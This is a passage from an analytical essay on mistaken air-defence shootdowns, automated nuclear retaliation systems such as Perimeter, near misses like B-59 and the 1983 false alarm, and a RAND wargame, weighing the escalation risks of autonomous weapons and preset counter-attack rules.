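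The Defense Science Board criticised Patriot's whole way of operating. The system ran largely automatically, and the Army had trained its operators to trust the software, which would make sense under a heavy missile attack. But in 30 days of war, the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. Hostile contacts were therefore very rare, and the base-rate calculation shows that mistaken attacks are most common under that condition. Ding counts the three incidents as a quarter of Patriot's 12 engagements. Patriot did not fire at the F-16, however, so a stricter count is two wrong targets in 11 engagements, or 18 per cent.

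The board recommended giving operators more control. Ding doubts that this would have been enough, because the IFF problems left operators little time or information to overrule the software. An operator needs other evidence about the target to correct a false classification.

### Ukraine International Airlines 752

The Iranian air defence operator who shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 did not have the approval that the rules required. On 3 January 2020, a US drone strike killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. Early on 8 January, Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed US troops, and its air defences prepared for a US response. The authorities left the airspace around Tehran open to civilian flights.

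The Boeing 737 took off from Tehran at 06:12. Within a few minutes, an air-defence unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards fired two missiles at it from a Tor-M1, a mobile short-range system, and all 176 people on board died. Iran's Aircraft Accident Investigation Board reported in 2021 that the unit had been misaligned after a move, so its bearings were off by 107 degrees. This made the airliner appear to be flying towards the capital when it was climbing away from the airport.

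The operator reported the contact, but the message did not reach the coordination centre. The unit's procedures did not allow an operator to fire without a reply, but the operator fired anyway, less than a minute after detecting the aircraft. A Revolutionary Guards commander, Amir Ali Hajizadeh, said the operator had mistaken it for a cruise missile and had ten seconds to decide.

If this account is accurate, a lock that kept the missiles from firing without approval would have saved the aircraft. The border patrol's restrained rules include such a lock, which its counter-attack rules remove. An autonomous launcher that had the same alignment error and was permitted to fire when cut off would have attacked the airliner without anyone disobeying an order.

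Iran investigated its own forces, and outsiders could not check all of its evidence. A Canadian forensic team reported in 2021 that it had found no evidence of a planned attack, but it held senior Iranian officials responsible as well as the operator. Officials were responsible for deciding whether to close the airspace, and closing it would have protected the airliner even if the launcher was badly aligned and the operator was frightened.

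### USS Gettysburg and the Super Hornets

Two serious misidentifications happened within days of each other in December 2024. On 25 December, Azerbaijan Airlines flight 8243 crashed in Kazakhstan, killing 38 people, after an explosion damaged it near Grozny in Russia. President Vladimir Putin acknowledged in October 2025 that Russian air-defence missiles had exploded close to it. The other case, in which the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US fighter over the Red Sea, is better documented because the US Navy published a 152-page investigation.

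The crew of USS Gettysburg had good reason to be alert. The Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen, had tried to attack US Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023. On the evening of 21 December 2024, aircraft from the carrier Harry S. Truman bombed Houthi targets, and the Houthis responded with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the crew expected. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that Gettysburg, which coordinated the carrier group's air defence, had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group.

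As the Super Hornets returned, people on the cruiser believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the crew labelled two of the jets "unknown" instead of "friendly" and then mistook them for cruise missiles. The sailors on watch did not know that the identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment was faulty. Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. The cruiser had also reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and a radar aircraft overhead was also having problems.

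The captain decided to fire. One missile destroyed a jet that was about to land, but its two crew members had already ejected, and nobody died in the incident. About a minute later the ship fired at a second jet, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind it. The crew also targeted a third jet but did not fire. Somebody called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, yet the strike group's battle watch captain took almost five minutes to order a ceasefire.

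Word of a possible mistake was spreading through the strike group by radio, but nobody gave an order in response, even though there was enough time to act. An officer supervising an autonomous weapon could fail in the same way.

*Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025) blamed a lack of joint training, poor cohesion in the group and weak "forceful backup" (speaking up when somebody else is making a mistake) on the cruiser. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the regional fleet commander, admitted that he had failed to assess the risk that had built up in the group. The Navy also found that the IFF software problem affected other ships, and has spent more than $55 million correcting flaws in Aegis since the incident.

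Investigators called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to The Washington Times (2025). Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) adds that they judged it by the information the captain had at hand. Fogarty had called Rogers's decision prudent in 1988, although accurate altitude readings were available on consoles in the control room. The situations differed, because Rogers was in a gunfight and the aircraft approaching him was in fact Iranian. Still, two inquiries by the same navy reached opposite verdicts on captains who both fired on harmless aircraft with poor information, so official findings of fault don't reliably show how avoidable a mistake was.

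### Machines, people and rules

Faulty equipment, human error and badly designed rules combined in different ways.

| Aircraft | Equipment | People | Rules and procedures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655 | Accurate tracking, but a poor altitude display | Stray code linked to the wrong aircraft, and a climb reported as a descent | Unknown aircraft assumed to be an enemy |
| Tornado | False classification and failed IFF | Inexperienced crew accepted the classification | Criteria for a missile that an aircraft could meet |
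| F/A-18 over Iraq | Ghost tracks | Launchers made ready in automatic mode | Operators trained to trust largely automatic firing |
| Flight 752 | Message failed to reach the centre | Misaligned launcher, and a shot without approval | Airspace left open |
| Super Hornet | Faulty IFF and data link | Friendly jets labelled unknown, and no prompt order to cease fire | Air-defence plan not sent to every unit |

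Replacing the crews with software would have prevented some of these errors. A program would not have confused distance with altitude, and one that required approval would not have fired on flight 752. But the ghost tracks, the failed IFF equipment and the misaligned launcher would also have misled software, perhaps more reliably than they misled people. Software could be programmed to compare several sources and hold fire when they disagree, but that restraint conflicts with a counter-attack posture, which commanders adopt because they do not want to wait until doubts are resolved.

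Vincennes faced the same base-rate problem as the Patriot batteries, because at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through the area controlled from Oman in one week of July 1988.

### Why the mistakes did not start wider wars

None of these errors is known to have widened a conflict, but most had little chance of doing so. The Patriots and the Gettysburg hit aircraft from their own side. Britain had no reason to attack the United States over the Tornado, and held an inquiry instead. Iran shot down flight 752 as it was leaving Iran's own capital, and many of the victims were Iranian. The United States had suffered no new attack. Ukraine and Canada also lost many people, but neither had a military option against Iran that its government would seriously consider.

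Of these cases, only Iran Air 655 involved an attack by one side on people from its adversary's country, so it is the only direct evidence of how a government responds to such a mistake. Iran was far weaker than the US Navy and exhausted after nearly eight years of war with Iraq. Two weeks after the shootdown, it accepted a United Nations ceasefire with Iraq. Some historians think the shootdown contributed to that decision because Iranian leaders took it as a sign that the United States was about to join the war against them. If so, the misunderstanding helped end the war, but a stronger or less exhausted government might have responded to the same apparent threat with force.

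The US government's response did little to calm matters. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that Crowe argued Iran was mainly responsible, and that both he and Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci denied that negligence had played a part. Carlucci withdrew the only censure, a letter to the officer who had passed on the false reports about the aircraft. President Ronald Reagan expressed deep regret in a note to Iran but did not formally apologise. Iran took the case to the International Court of Justice, and the two governments settled it in 1996.

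Iran denied responsibility for flight 752 for three days, and its eventual admission set off protests at home. Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom brought a case against Iran at the International Court of Justice in 2023. The crisis between Iran and the United States eased around the time of the shootdown, but for other reasons. Iran had already retaliated publicly for Soleimani's death, and President Donald Trump announced on 8 January that Iran appeared to be standing down. The downing of the Azerbaijani airliner caused a long diplomatic quarrel with Russia, but Azerbaijan had little to gain from fighting a much larger neighbour.

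In each case governments also had time to find out what had happened, deny it, apologise or go to court, because no machine on the other side fired back. Automated retaliation would remove that time. The record is therefore reassuring when governments decide how to respond to a mistake, but it provides little evidence about what would happen if machines did. The F-16 pilot's attack on the Patriot battery is a warning, because the pilot fired before anyone could explain the mistake.

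A mistaken attack can also contribute to a later one even if nobody retaliates, because it can change the rules of engagement. Nobody retaliated for Iraq's mistaken attack on the Stark, and it did not lead to war between Iraq and the United States. But it led to rules that told US captains not to wait for the first shot, and Fogarty listed the Stark among the factors behind Rogers's decision to fire 14 months later.

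Researchers still disagree about whether wars can begin by accident. Ding cites Dan Reiter's 1995 article, which argues that pre-emptive wars almost never happen, and Andrew Szarejko's 2021 study of wars between the United States and Native American nations. The air-defence cases cannot settle the question because the injured side rarely had both a reason and the means to fight.

### Tightly coupled systems and badly designed software

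Engineers and political scientists have offered three main explanations for accidents of this kind, and each suggests a different remedy. According to normal accidents theory, some systems will inevitably fail because they are both complex, meaning that their parts interact in ways nobody expects, and tightly coupled, meaning that each event quickly leads to the next and people have little time to interrupt it. Unexpected problems need decisions by people on the spot who understand the system, but fast-moving ones need central control, and an organisation cannot fully provide both. The theory therefore suggests using fewer such systems, or making them slower and simpler.

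High-reliability theorists are more hopeful. They cite organisations, such as the crews of US nuclear submarines, that have run hazardous systems safely for long periods. These organisations defer to people with experience, study their failures and let operators depart from procedure when safety requires it. On this view, the remedy is better training and a better safety culture.

Ding argues that both theories start too late, because contractors and procurement officials make the most important choices before the military begins using the system. US weapons software has usually followed a "waterfall" process, in which the military fixes its requirements first and the contractor then designs, builds and tests the product in sequence. Operators try it near the end, when major changes are expensive. Confusing displays remain, hazards go unnoticed, and even known faults may stay because correcting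 them would mean redesigning the system.

The history of Aegis supports this account. In the 1970s, Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the main contractor, RCA, argued that the display should show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing. He had used similar equipment in the Vietnam War, but he lost the argument. Without that indicator, operators had to compare readings taken at different times and work out in their heads whether the aircraft was climbing. Jaffe recalled that the Navy reviewed the requirements in one meeting of a few hours.

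The General Accounting Office, which audits US government spending, had gathered independent evidence before the airliner was shot down. That evidence matters because recollections from someone who lost an argument can be unfair to the winners. The auditors found that the Aegis tests were unrealistic and that crews could work out roughly when and from which direction the test threats would come. A crew that did well in such tests might still struggle to pick out one airliner during a gunfight.

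Patriot had a longer history of known faults. During the 1991 Gulf War, a timing error made one battery miss a Scud missile that killed 28 US soldiers in Saudi Arabia. Specialists had already written a correction, but did not treat it as urgent because they thought operators were unlikely to run the computer long enough without a restart for the error to matter. Before the 2003 shootings, exercises had shown that the IFF system performed poorly, and testers had noticed that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. The Defense Science Board said it was puzzled that nobody had made a determined effort to fix the IFF problem.

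These facts count against the claim that such accidents are always unforeseeable. But normal accidents theory explains other parts of the record better. Ghost tracks came from an interaction between several radars that each worked properly, and the confusion over the airliner's track number may have arisen in a similar way. Ding accepts that the theory fits the loss of the F/A-18 best. Ding also argues that Aegis should have warned operators when it reassigned a track number, and that a better design process might have revealed the need for this warning. Both explanations can apply to the same accident, because the design process helps determine how complex and tightly coupled the system becomes.

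Ding's evidence is limited. Three of the four cases are accidents, which Ding chose partly because other researchers had used them to illustrate the rival theories. The fourth is the successful use of planning software to help the US Air Force fly more than 120,000 people out of Kabul in 2021. Its developers worked closely with users and repaired an outage within 12 hours. But this software does not have to identify hostile aircraft, and Ding acknowledges that one mission cannot establish a safety record. Nobody has compared accident rates across many weapons developed in different ways.

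The Navy published its findings on Gettysburg after Ding's article, so the case is a further test of Ding's argument. The fleet-wide IFF fault fits that argument well. Yet more than 30 US warships fought in the same campaign, and only Gettysburg shot down a Super Hornet. The shared software cannot explain that difference by itself. The cruiser's long separation from its group, its repeated equipment failures and the silence of people who might have objected explain more of it, as high-reliability theory would predict. Software design seems to have made a mistake more likely on many ships, and training and maintenance helped determine where it happened.

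Ding's argument is stronger for autonomous weapons. On Vincennes, the rule that treats an unknown contact as hostile was an instruction to people, and Rogers could still hold fire at 20 miles. In a border patrol vehicle, the same rule is part of the software, so a poor choice by the designers would directly cause the mistaken attack instead of making a crew's work harder.

### Gaps in the evidence

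Official inquiries begin when something goes wrong, so they contain little evidence of how often crews correctly held fire. The Vincennes report includes a partial record of encounters, in which US forces in the Gulf challenged aircraft 150 times in the month before the shooting. Of those challenges, 125 were to Iranian military aircraft and two were to commercial aircraft. Even a challenge could be dangerous, as in June 1988, when a British Airways flight nearly hit another airliner after obeying a US warship's order to turn. Without a full record of such encounters, nobody can calculate an error rate or tell whether a readier posture also prevented attacks.

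Military secrecy leaves further gaps in the record. The published Vincennes report omits most of the rules of engagement, and the full Defense Science Board report on Patriot is classified. Ding observes that serving officers usually run such inquiries and have reason not to implicate senior procurement officials. The Vincennes report never mentions RCA, the contractor that developed the ship's Aegis combat system.

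The main cases all happened during or soon after fighting, not in a crisis in the strict sense. The United States and Iran were already exchanging fire in 1988 and had just attacked each other's forces in 2020, and the other two cases happened during open fighting. A crew that has recently come under fire has better reason to suspect an unknown contact than a crew at a border post in a tense but peaceful week. In peacetime, a crew might find the same false alarm easier to doubt, but firing would do more political damage because it would be the first shot.

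Air defence crews mistook two airliners for threats even though airliners have schedules, assigned routes and transponders. A truck on a border road usually has none of these, so the patrol would start with less information. But the truck is much slower than a jet, and the patrol can retreat while its thermal camera gets a better view. A cruiser with a supposed fighter closing at five or six miles a minute could not retreat or get a better view.

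## Systems built to strike back on preset conditions

The officers on Vincennes and Gettysburg made their decisions with the aircraft already on their screens. A government can instead decide years earlier, by setting the conditions for a counter-attack and building equipment that acts when they are met. The Soviet Union came closest to doing this with nuclear weapons through Perimeter, a system often called the Dead Hand.

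### How Perimeter works

Soviet planners feared a strike that would kill the country's leaders before they could order retaliation. Many missiles might survive in their silos, but their crews would never receive the order to launch. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes how the Perimeter system was meant to get that order to them.

People activate the system. In peacetime, the Soviet command network physically cannot carry out a launch order. The top political and military leaders, probably including the head of state, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff, must first agree to send a "preliminary command" that enables it to do so. Like the brigade commander's order on the border, this command changes the posture without launching an attack, so the leaders might send it on a warning they only half believe.

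The preliminary command also allows a reserve command post to order a launch by itself once it has confirmed nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and established that both the country's leaders and the General Staff's central command post are gone. According to *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, a network of sensors monitors for the light, radiation, ground shock and pressure of a nuclear blast, and the system then checks for contact with the General Staff. If no order to halt arrives within a set time, which accounts put at between 15 minutes and an hour, authority passes to duty officers in an underground bunker.

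The launch order then travels by rocket. In *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, Blair (1993) explains that command rockets fly over the missile fields for about 30 minutes and transmit firing signals directly to the missiles, bypassing the local crews. On 13 November 1984, US intelligence tracked a test of this system. A radio station near Moscow launched a command rocket from the Kapustin Yar test site, and its signal launched a long-range missile from Kazakhstan 40 minutes later.

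Perimeter's conditions are much stricter than the border patrol's, since they include nuclear explosions rather than just an approaching vehicle. Requiring several conditions at once also reduces false triggers, if their errors are independent. Suppose that during a crisis there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the sensors falsely detect an explosion, and a 1 in 100 chance that the link to the General Staff fails. If the two are unrelated, the chance of both is 1 in 100,000. If half of the false detections come from events that also cut the link, the chance of both rises to about 1 in 2,000.

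When an interviewer asked a Soviet general whether an earthquake could set the system off, the general replied that it was switched on only in a crisis. That prevents accidents at other times, but once a crisis had led to conventional attacks, communications would be more likely to fail for other reasons.

### Disagreement about the last step

The general was Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, a set of interviews conducted for the Pentagon (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), records his claim in 1992 that the system would launch every remaining missile without anyone pushing a button. Nine months later Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, told Hines and colleagues that his team had designed the automatic trigger but that it "was never realized". Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, had rejected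 it on Korobushin's advice.

One of them may have been wrong, or they may have been describing different things. The 1984 test showed that the command rockets existed, and Korobushin may have spoken of the rockets and the proposed trigger as one system. Both records come from notes rather than a full transcript, so the distinction could easily have been lost.

Most of the other evidence supports Surikov. Podvig reports that Soviet documents from the 1980s discuss turning on a fully automatic mode in a "threatening period" and notifying the adversary. The idea lacked support among the leaders, and the system never operated in that mode. David Hoffman, who wrote a history of the Dead Hand, told Daily Kos (2009) that planners had dropped full automation as too risky and left duty officers with a checklist of three conditions. Blair describes a small team that carries out "certain mechanical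 procedures" while the rest is automatic.

These accounts do not establish how much discretion the officers have. They add little judgement if their job is only to confirm three conditions and launch, but if they may weigh the whole situation, they could consider whether a single explosion was an accident. Podvig thinks Soviet leaders might have chosen not to retaliate for one detonation, but nobody outside the system knows whether the officers in the bunker could make the same choice.

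Russian officials have confirmed little beyond Perimeter's existence. Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, said in 2011 that it was on combat duty. In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, alluded to the Dead Hand in an online quarrel with President Donald Trump, while sarcastically calling it non-existent. Trump announced the next day that two US nuclear submarines would move in response to Medvedev's statements. The exchange showed that an official can use the system's reputation as a threat without revealing how it works today or describing its rules.

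### Submarine B-59

During the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet Navy gave submarine captains advance authority instead of building an automatic system. Four submarines left for Cuba on 1 October 1962, each carrying one nuclear torpedo. The US Navy did not know about these torpedoes (Burr and Blanton, 2002, *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis*).

The Maritime Executive's *Cuban Missile Crisis When Soviet Subs Nearly Used Nuclear Arms* quotes Ryurik Ketov, captain of one of the four submarines, recalling an admiral's spoken instructions. A captain could use a nuclear torpedo if an attack made a hole in the hull under water, if gunfire made one after the submarine surfaced, or if Moscow gave the order. Ketov remembered the admiral adding that captains should use the nuclear weapons first and work out what to do afterwards.

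On 27 October, US ships surrounded one of the submarines, B-59, and dropped practice depth charges to make it surface. Vadim Orlov, who led its radio intercept team, describes the conditions on board in the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*. The batteries were almost empty, the temperature was between 45 and 60 degrees Celsius, and men were fainting from the bad air. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not reach the General Staff. After a louder explosion, he ordered the nuclear torpedo readied, shouting that war might already have started. He then consulted the deputy political officer and Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, and decided to surface.

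Ketov, who was not on board, says the most dangerous moment came after B-59 surfaced. The National Security Archive (2022) gives this version alongside a 1997 talk by Arkhipov. US aircraft flew 20 to 30 metres above the submarine with searchlights on and fired more than 300 cannon shells past it. Savitsky took this for an attack and called for an urgent dive and the nuclear torpedo, but a signals officer was blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling and called the captain back, and the order never reached the torpedo officer.

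In the popular version, three officers had to agree to fire the torpedo and Arkhipov refused. The National Interest's *Exposed* reports that two officers' approval was normally enough, and that Arkhipov was aboard B-59 by coincidence. Neither Orlov nor Ketov describes a formal vote. Orlov says that Savitsky, the captain, calmed down after consulting the others, while Ketov says that Arkhipov talked him out of a mistake. Arkhipov did not mention this role in his own talk. Peace News argues that the survivors' accounts may not conflict, since Savitsky could have ordered the torpedo prepared under water and panicked again on the surface.

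A machine that applied Ketov's three conditions literally would have held fire, because the hull had no hole and Moscow had sent no order. Here a strict preset rule would have been safer than the captain. But a counter-attack rule written to respond to signs of attack, such as explosions beside the hull while contact with Moscow was lost, would have fired while the submarine was still under water. A machine designed to fire within seconds would also have left no time for anyone to correct its reading of the situation, as Arkhipov could correct Savitsky's.

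### The false alarm of September 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system that had formally been in service for nine months reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then several more. The computer rated the warning at its highest level of confidence.

Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, checked the equipment and software with the crew, and they found no fault. They looked at the satellite's visual picture, which showed no launch. Petrov reported a false alarm, though he privately put the odds of a real attack at about even. An investigation reportedly concluded that the software had misread a signal in difficult lighting.

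According to Podvig, Petrov had several reasons for doubt. A surprise attack seemed unlikely even in a tense year, a real one would have involved far more than a few missiles, and the new system was not yet trusted. A programmer could have written a rule for the number of missiles, for example by requiring at least 100. The other reasons depended on knowledge of politics and of the system's weaknesses, and the system's confidence rating reflected neither.

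It is less certain that Petrov prevented a nuclear war. According to the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022), Podvig's research site, the alarm had gone up the chain of command automatically, and officers at three or more higher levels would have assessed it. Under Soviet procedure, leaders would at most have sent the preliminary command and waited for explosions. Bruce Blair, by contrast, thought leaders with only minutes to decide would have retaliated.

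Korobushin's testimony partly supports Blair. The general said the missile forces aimed to launch as soon as they detected an attack, and could send an order to every site in 13 seconds. But Korobushin also said they did not consider an attack confirmed until radar had tracked the missiles, about 14 minutes before impact. Radar would have found nothing in 1983, so even by this account the satellite alarm was not enough to confirm an attack, although nobody can know what frightened leaders would have done while they waited.

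A rule that launched missiles on the satellite's warning alone would have started a war. Perimeter's conditions would not have been met, because there were no explosions. The danger of a preset response therefore depends heavily on whether its conditions require actual damage or only a prediction of damage.

| Incident | Possible preset rule | Result if a machine had followed it |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 alarm | Launch when satellites report several missiles | Nuclear launch |
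| 1983 alarm | Launch only if radar confirms the missiles | No launch |
| 1983 alarm | Perimeter's conditions | No launch |
| B-59 | Fire if explosions are close and contact is lost | Nuclear torpedo fired |
| B-59 | Fire only if the hull is holed or Moscow orders it | No shot |
| Mistaken alert in the mid-1970s | Obey any alert order from above | About 30 command centres on alert |

The last row comes from an incident that Podvig describes. A technical fault sent an order for combat alert to about 30 command centres of the Soviet missile forces. Only one obeyed. Officers at the others recognised that something was wrong and ignored the standard procedure. If identical software had replaced the officers, every centre would probably have carried out the order, and US intelligence might then have noticed a large part of the Soviet missile force going on alert for no visible reason.

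According to Podvig, false alarms did not escalate partly because Soviet warning systems were unreliable and operators had learned to doubt them. Better equipment would give fewer false alarms, but it might also make officers less likely to question the ones that remained, as happened with the Patriot crews in Iraq. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* suggests that screens should show what the sensor measured. Petrov's screen, for example, could have displayed "flash", leaving him to consider what had caused it.

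### The problem with famous near misses

B-59 and the 1983 alarm are famous partly because they ended well. If either had led to nuclear war, there might be few historians left to study it, so good decisions are overrepresented in the surviving record. The air-defence cases help correct this bias because they include several crews who faced similar uncertainty and fired on harmless aircraft.

The record also omits most of the alarms. US warning centres held 1,500 to 2,000 conferences a year about possible missile launches in 1979 and 1980, according to the Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Nuclear weapons, AI and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023). Officers judged fewer than 100 a year to be potentially threatening to North America. In most of these cases, the ordinary checks worked without any one person having to avert a disaster.

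Some Soviet alarms were equally undramatic. In January 1978 a radar commander in the Far East ran a training program without warning headquarters, to impress a visiting party official. The program simulated a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached the General Staff. The early-warning army cancelled it about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land, and nobody started the retaliation procedure.

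Missile warning systems have operated since about 1960, some 66 years, without a false alarm leading to a nuclear launch, but this record offers only limited reassurance. By the same rule that applied to weapons tests, it excludes, at 95 per cent confidence, only a constant risk above about 4.5 per cent a year. People were also involved at almost every decisive step, so the record provides hardly any evidence about how a fully automatic system would have performed.

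### A mine that listens and a program that hits back

Conventional weapons have gone further than Perimeter in removing people from the decision to fire. CAPTOR, which the US Navy introduced in 1979 and retired in the early 2000s, was a torpedo in a capsule anchored to the seabed. It released the torpedo without human approval when it detected a sound that matched a submarine. According to public descriptions, it could tell submarines from surface ships, but there is less public detail on how well it could tell a hostile submarine from a neutral one. CAPTOR shows that navies will field such a weapon, but because no combat use is publicly known, it doesn't show how one would perform in a crisis.

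The only human decision was to lay the mine. After that, whether it attacked depended on the sound stored in it and where it had been laid. This arrangement suits a barrier that a navy has told everyone to avoid, but in a crisis a submarine could cross the barrier because nobody on board knew about it.

MonsterMind is much less well documented. Edward Snowden, the former contractor who leaked US National Security Agency files, described it in a 2014 interview with Wired. The program would watch internet traffic for signs of a foreign cyberattack and block the attack automatically. Snowden said it would also strike back without human involvement. That claim rests on his word, and no published document confirms that the program ever entered service.

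Snowden's objection to the program is sound even if it was never finished. Attackers often route their traffic through computers in other countries, so an automatic counterattack could hit a hospital in an uninvolved country. Perimeter did not have to identify the attacker, because its missiles already had targets. It would have retaliated against the United States even if somebody else had caused the explosions.

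### Whether insecurity leads states to automate

Like Horowitz's 2026 paper, *A Stable Nuclear Future?* argues that states unsure of surviving a first strike are most drawn to automation. The Soviet case partly fits this argument. Korobushin said that the missile forces were "very much afraid" of a US first strike from the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s. Soviet documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) also show that senior intelligence, military and political figures feared one in 1983, to varying degrees. The United States, which felt more secure, addressed the same problem as Perimeter with people in place of most of the equipment. According to Blair, it gave some military commanders authority to order retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on US soil.

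Yet Soviet leaders apparently rejected the fully automatic mode around the time their fear was greatest. If Surikov is right, Akhromeev turned it down no earlier than September 1984, when he became chief of the General Staff. The leaders seem to have been afraid enough to have an automatic system designed, but not enough to accept it.

It is also unclear how vulnerable the Soviet forces were. Podvig writes that in the 1970s planners were confident that many missiles would survive, as long as orders could reach them. Under the assumptions in one document, only about 15 per cent of mobile launchers would survive an attack, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Surikov, however, said that truly knowledgeable leaders did not believe their forces could absorb an attack and respond effectively, and so preferred to strike first. In Podvig's account, the weak point was command,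 which would explain why the Soviet Union built a system to carry orders rather than one to launch on warning.

This kind of automation may even have made Soviet leaders more patient. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* cites former Soviet officers who said that Perimeter was meant to reassure their own leaders. Leaders who knew that retaliation would follow even if they waited had less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. This purpose also explains why the Soviet Union could keep the system secret, since a doomsday machine can deter an enemy only if the enemy knows about it.

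The Soviet computer program VRYAN had the opposite effect. The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, built it to compare US and Soviet strength and show leaders when they would need to strike first. Intelligence officers tended to send in reports that matched what the leaders already feared, and the program's results then seemed to confirm those fears. Although VRYAN was only advisory, it is the closest historical precedent for a machine that changes a weapon's posture because relations between two states have worsened. It failed because of biased information rather than faulty equipment.

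CAPTOR and MonsterMind suggest that insecurity is only one motive for building such systems. The US Navy wanted CAPTOR to guard deep water without a crew there, and a cyber defence like MonsterMind has to respond faster than people can. Neither reason depends on a government fearing for its survival. Insecurity therefore explains nuclear automation better than automated guns, mines or border patrols, for which convenience may be reason enough.

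Current positions on nuclear launch mostly keep a person in charge. Only the US president can order the use of US nuclear weapons, as the Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* explains. In November 2024, the US and Chinese presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a discussion with two former US officials, calls this "only the starting point", because AI could still be used in the early-warning and command systems that inform the decision.

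Russia's published position has moved towards faster launch. Its 2020 doctrine allowed a nuclear response if Russia had reliable data that it was under ballistic missile attack, and a 2024 revision extended this to a massive launch of aircraft and other weapons against it. Podvig cautions that the wording may be meant to keep adversaries uncertain and that the procedure may not have changed. If Russia did adopt launch on warning, an error like the one in 1983 would be much more dangerous, even with the president making the decision.

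North Korea has made the most explicit public commitment to automatic retaliation, and Horowitz (2026) considered it among the states most likely to be tempted by such systems. A 2022 law requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the country's nuclear command system. The law does not specify whether a machine or an officer with standing orders would launch the strike. Promises of human control can be just as vague, since Perimeter would satisfy most of them as long as someone in the bunker still had to complete the checklist.

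## Wargames and experiments with people

The Soviet records and the air-defence inquiries contain no case in which one government openly switched its weapons to autonomous fire during a crisis and a rival had to decide how to respond. Researchers have tried to study this decision by putting people into invented crises. In a wargame, players act as governments or military staffs, and umpires usually decide what their moves achieve. In a survey experiment, people read a short scenario in which the researcher varies one detail at random, and then choose a response. Both methods can produce surprises that a scenario written without participants cannot, because its writer decides how everyone in it reacts.

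### A wargame in which players set the autonomy

The wargame closest to a posture switch comes from *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), an exploratory RAND report by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues. In the scenario, which Wong described in the RAND interview *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), China is the dominant power in East Asia, the United States, Japan and South Korea are trying to balance against it, and every side has autonomous systems. The researchers asked whether a conflict could escalate at machine speed if machines made decisions that fast. Players set their systems to different levels of autonomy to signal resolve and commitment.

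The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese policy institute, published an account of the moves in December 2020. China began by declaring that it would impose its will on the region. The United States responded with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, a central AI system that advised Chinese commanders. The attack had little effect because the carrier was not modern enough to depend on Laoshi. Japan and the United States then held a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, and set their ships' missile defences to fully autonomous. China watched but took no action.

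This is the clearest posture switch in the account, and it provoked nobody. The Chinese players may have taken the signal seriously or regarded the exercise as routine. The setting was also fairly safe to switch on, because missile defences threaten only a side that launches missiles, whereas a border patrol that may fire on any approaching vehicle threatens people who have attacked nobody. A wargame can also make a signal clearer than it would be at sea, if the umpires tell the other team about a setting that nobody could see from outside.

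The game escalated by another route, which began when China, on the advice of its AI, sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The US players were bewildered and saw no point in the blockade, which failed. China then turned to unrestricted submarine operations to keep Japanese civilian ships in port, and sank an uncrewed cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. Japan and the United States considered this unacceptable and sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths.

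China retaliated with a full-scale missile attack on the Japanese and US fleets around the Senkakus. The fleets suffered casualties and withdrew out of range, and China declared victory. The US players said that if the game had continued, they would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers. Wong's team had speculated that robots might destroy each other without anybody caring. That was roughly what happened at first, but Wong recalled that the game changed once people died.

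RAND reports that the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation, and Wong said the machines escalated in ways that people did not expect and could not manage. The moves in the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's account support the claim about surprise better than the claim about speed. The one-ship blockade confused the US players because they could not work out its purpose, and they would have been just as confused if a machine had taken a week to choose it. Attacks on uncrewed ships and aircraft probably seemed low-risk to China, but its opponents found them intolerable. People then chose to sink the submarine. Speed may have mattered in some of these moves, such as the missile attack, but none of them clearly depended on a machine reacting faster than a person could.

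RAND also compared the two sides by who made the decisions and who was in danger. Japan and the United States mostly let people decide and sent machines into danger, while China let AI make many of its decisions but still had crews at risk. RAND judged the Japanese and American arrangement less likely to lead to escalation, because people can stop to reconsider and the loss of a machine creates less pressure to retaliate. However, it left Japan and the United States reacting to China, which decided when to escalate. A government could therefore want automated decisions even if it understood their danger.

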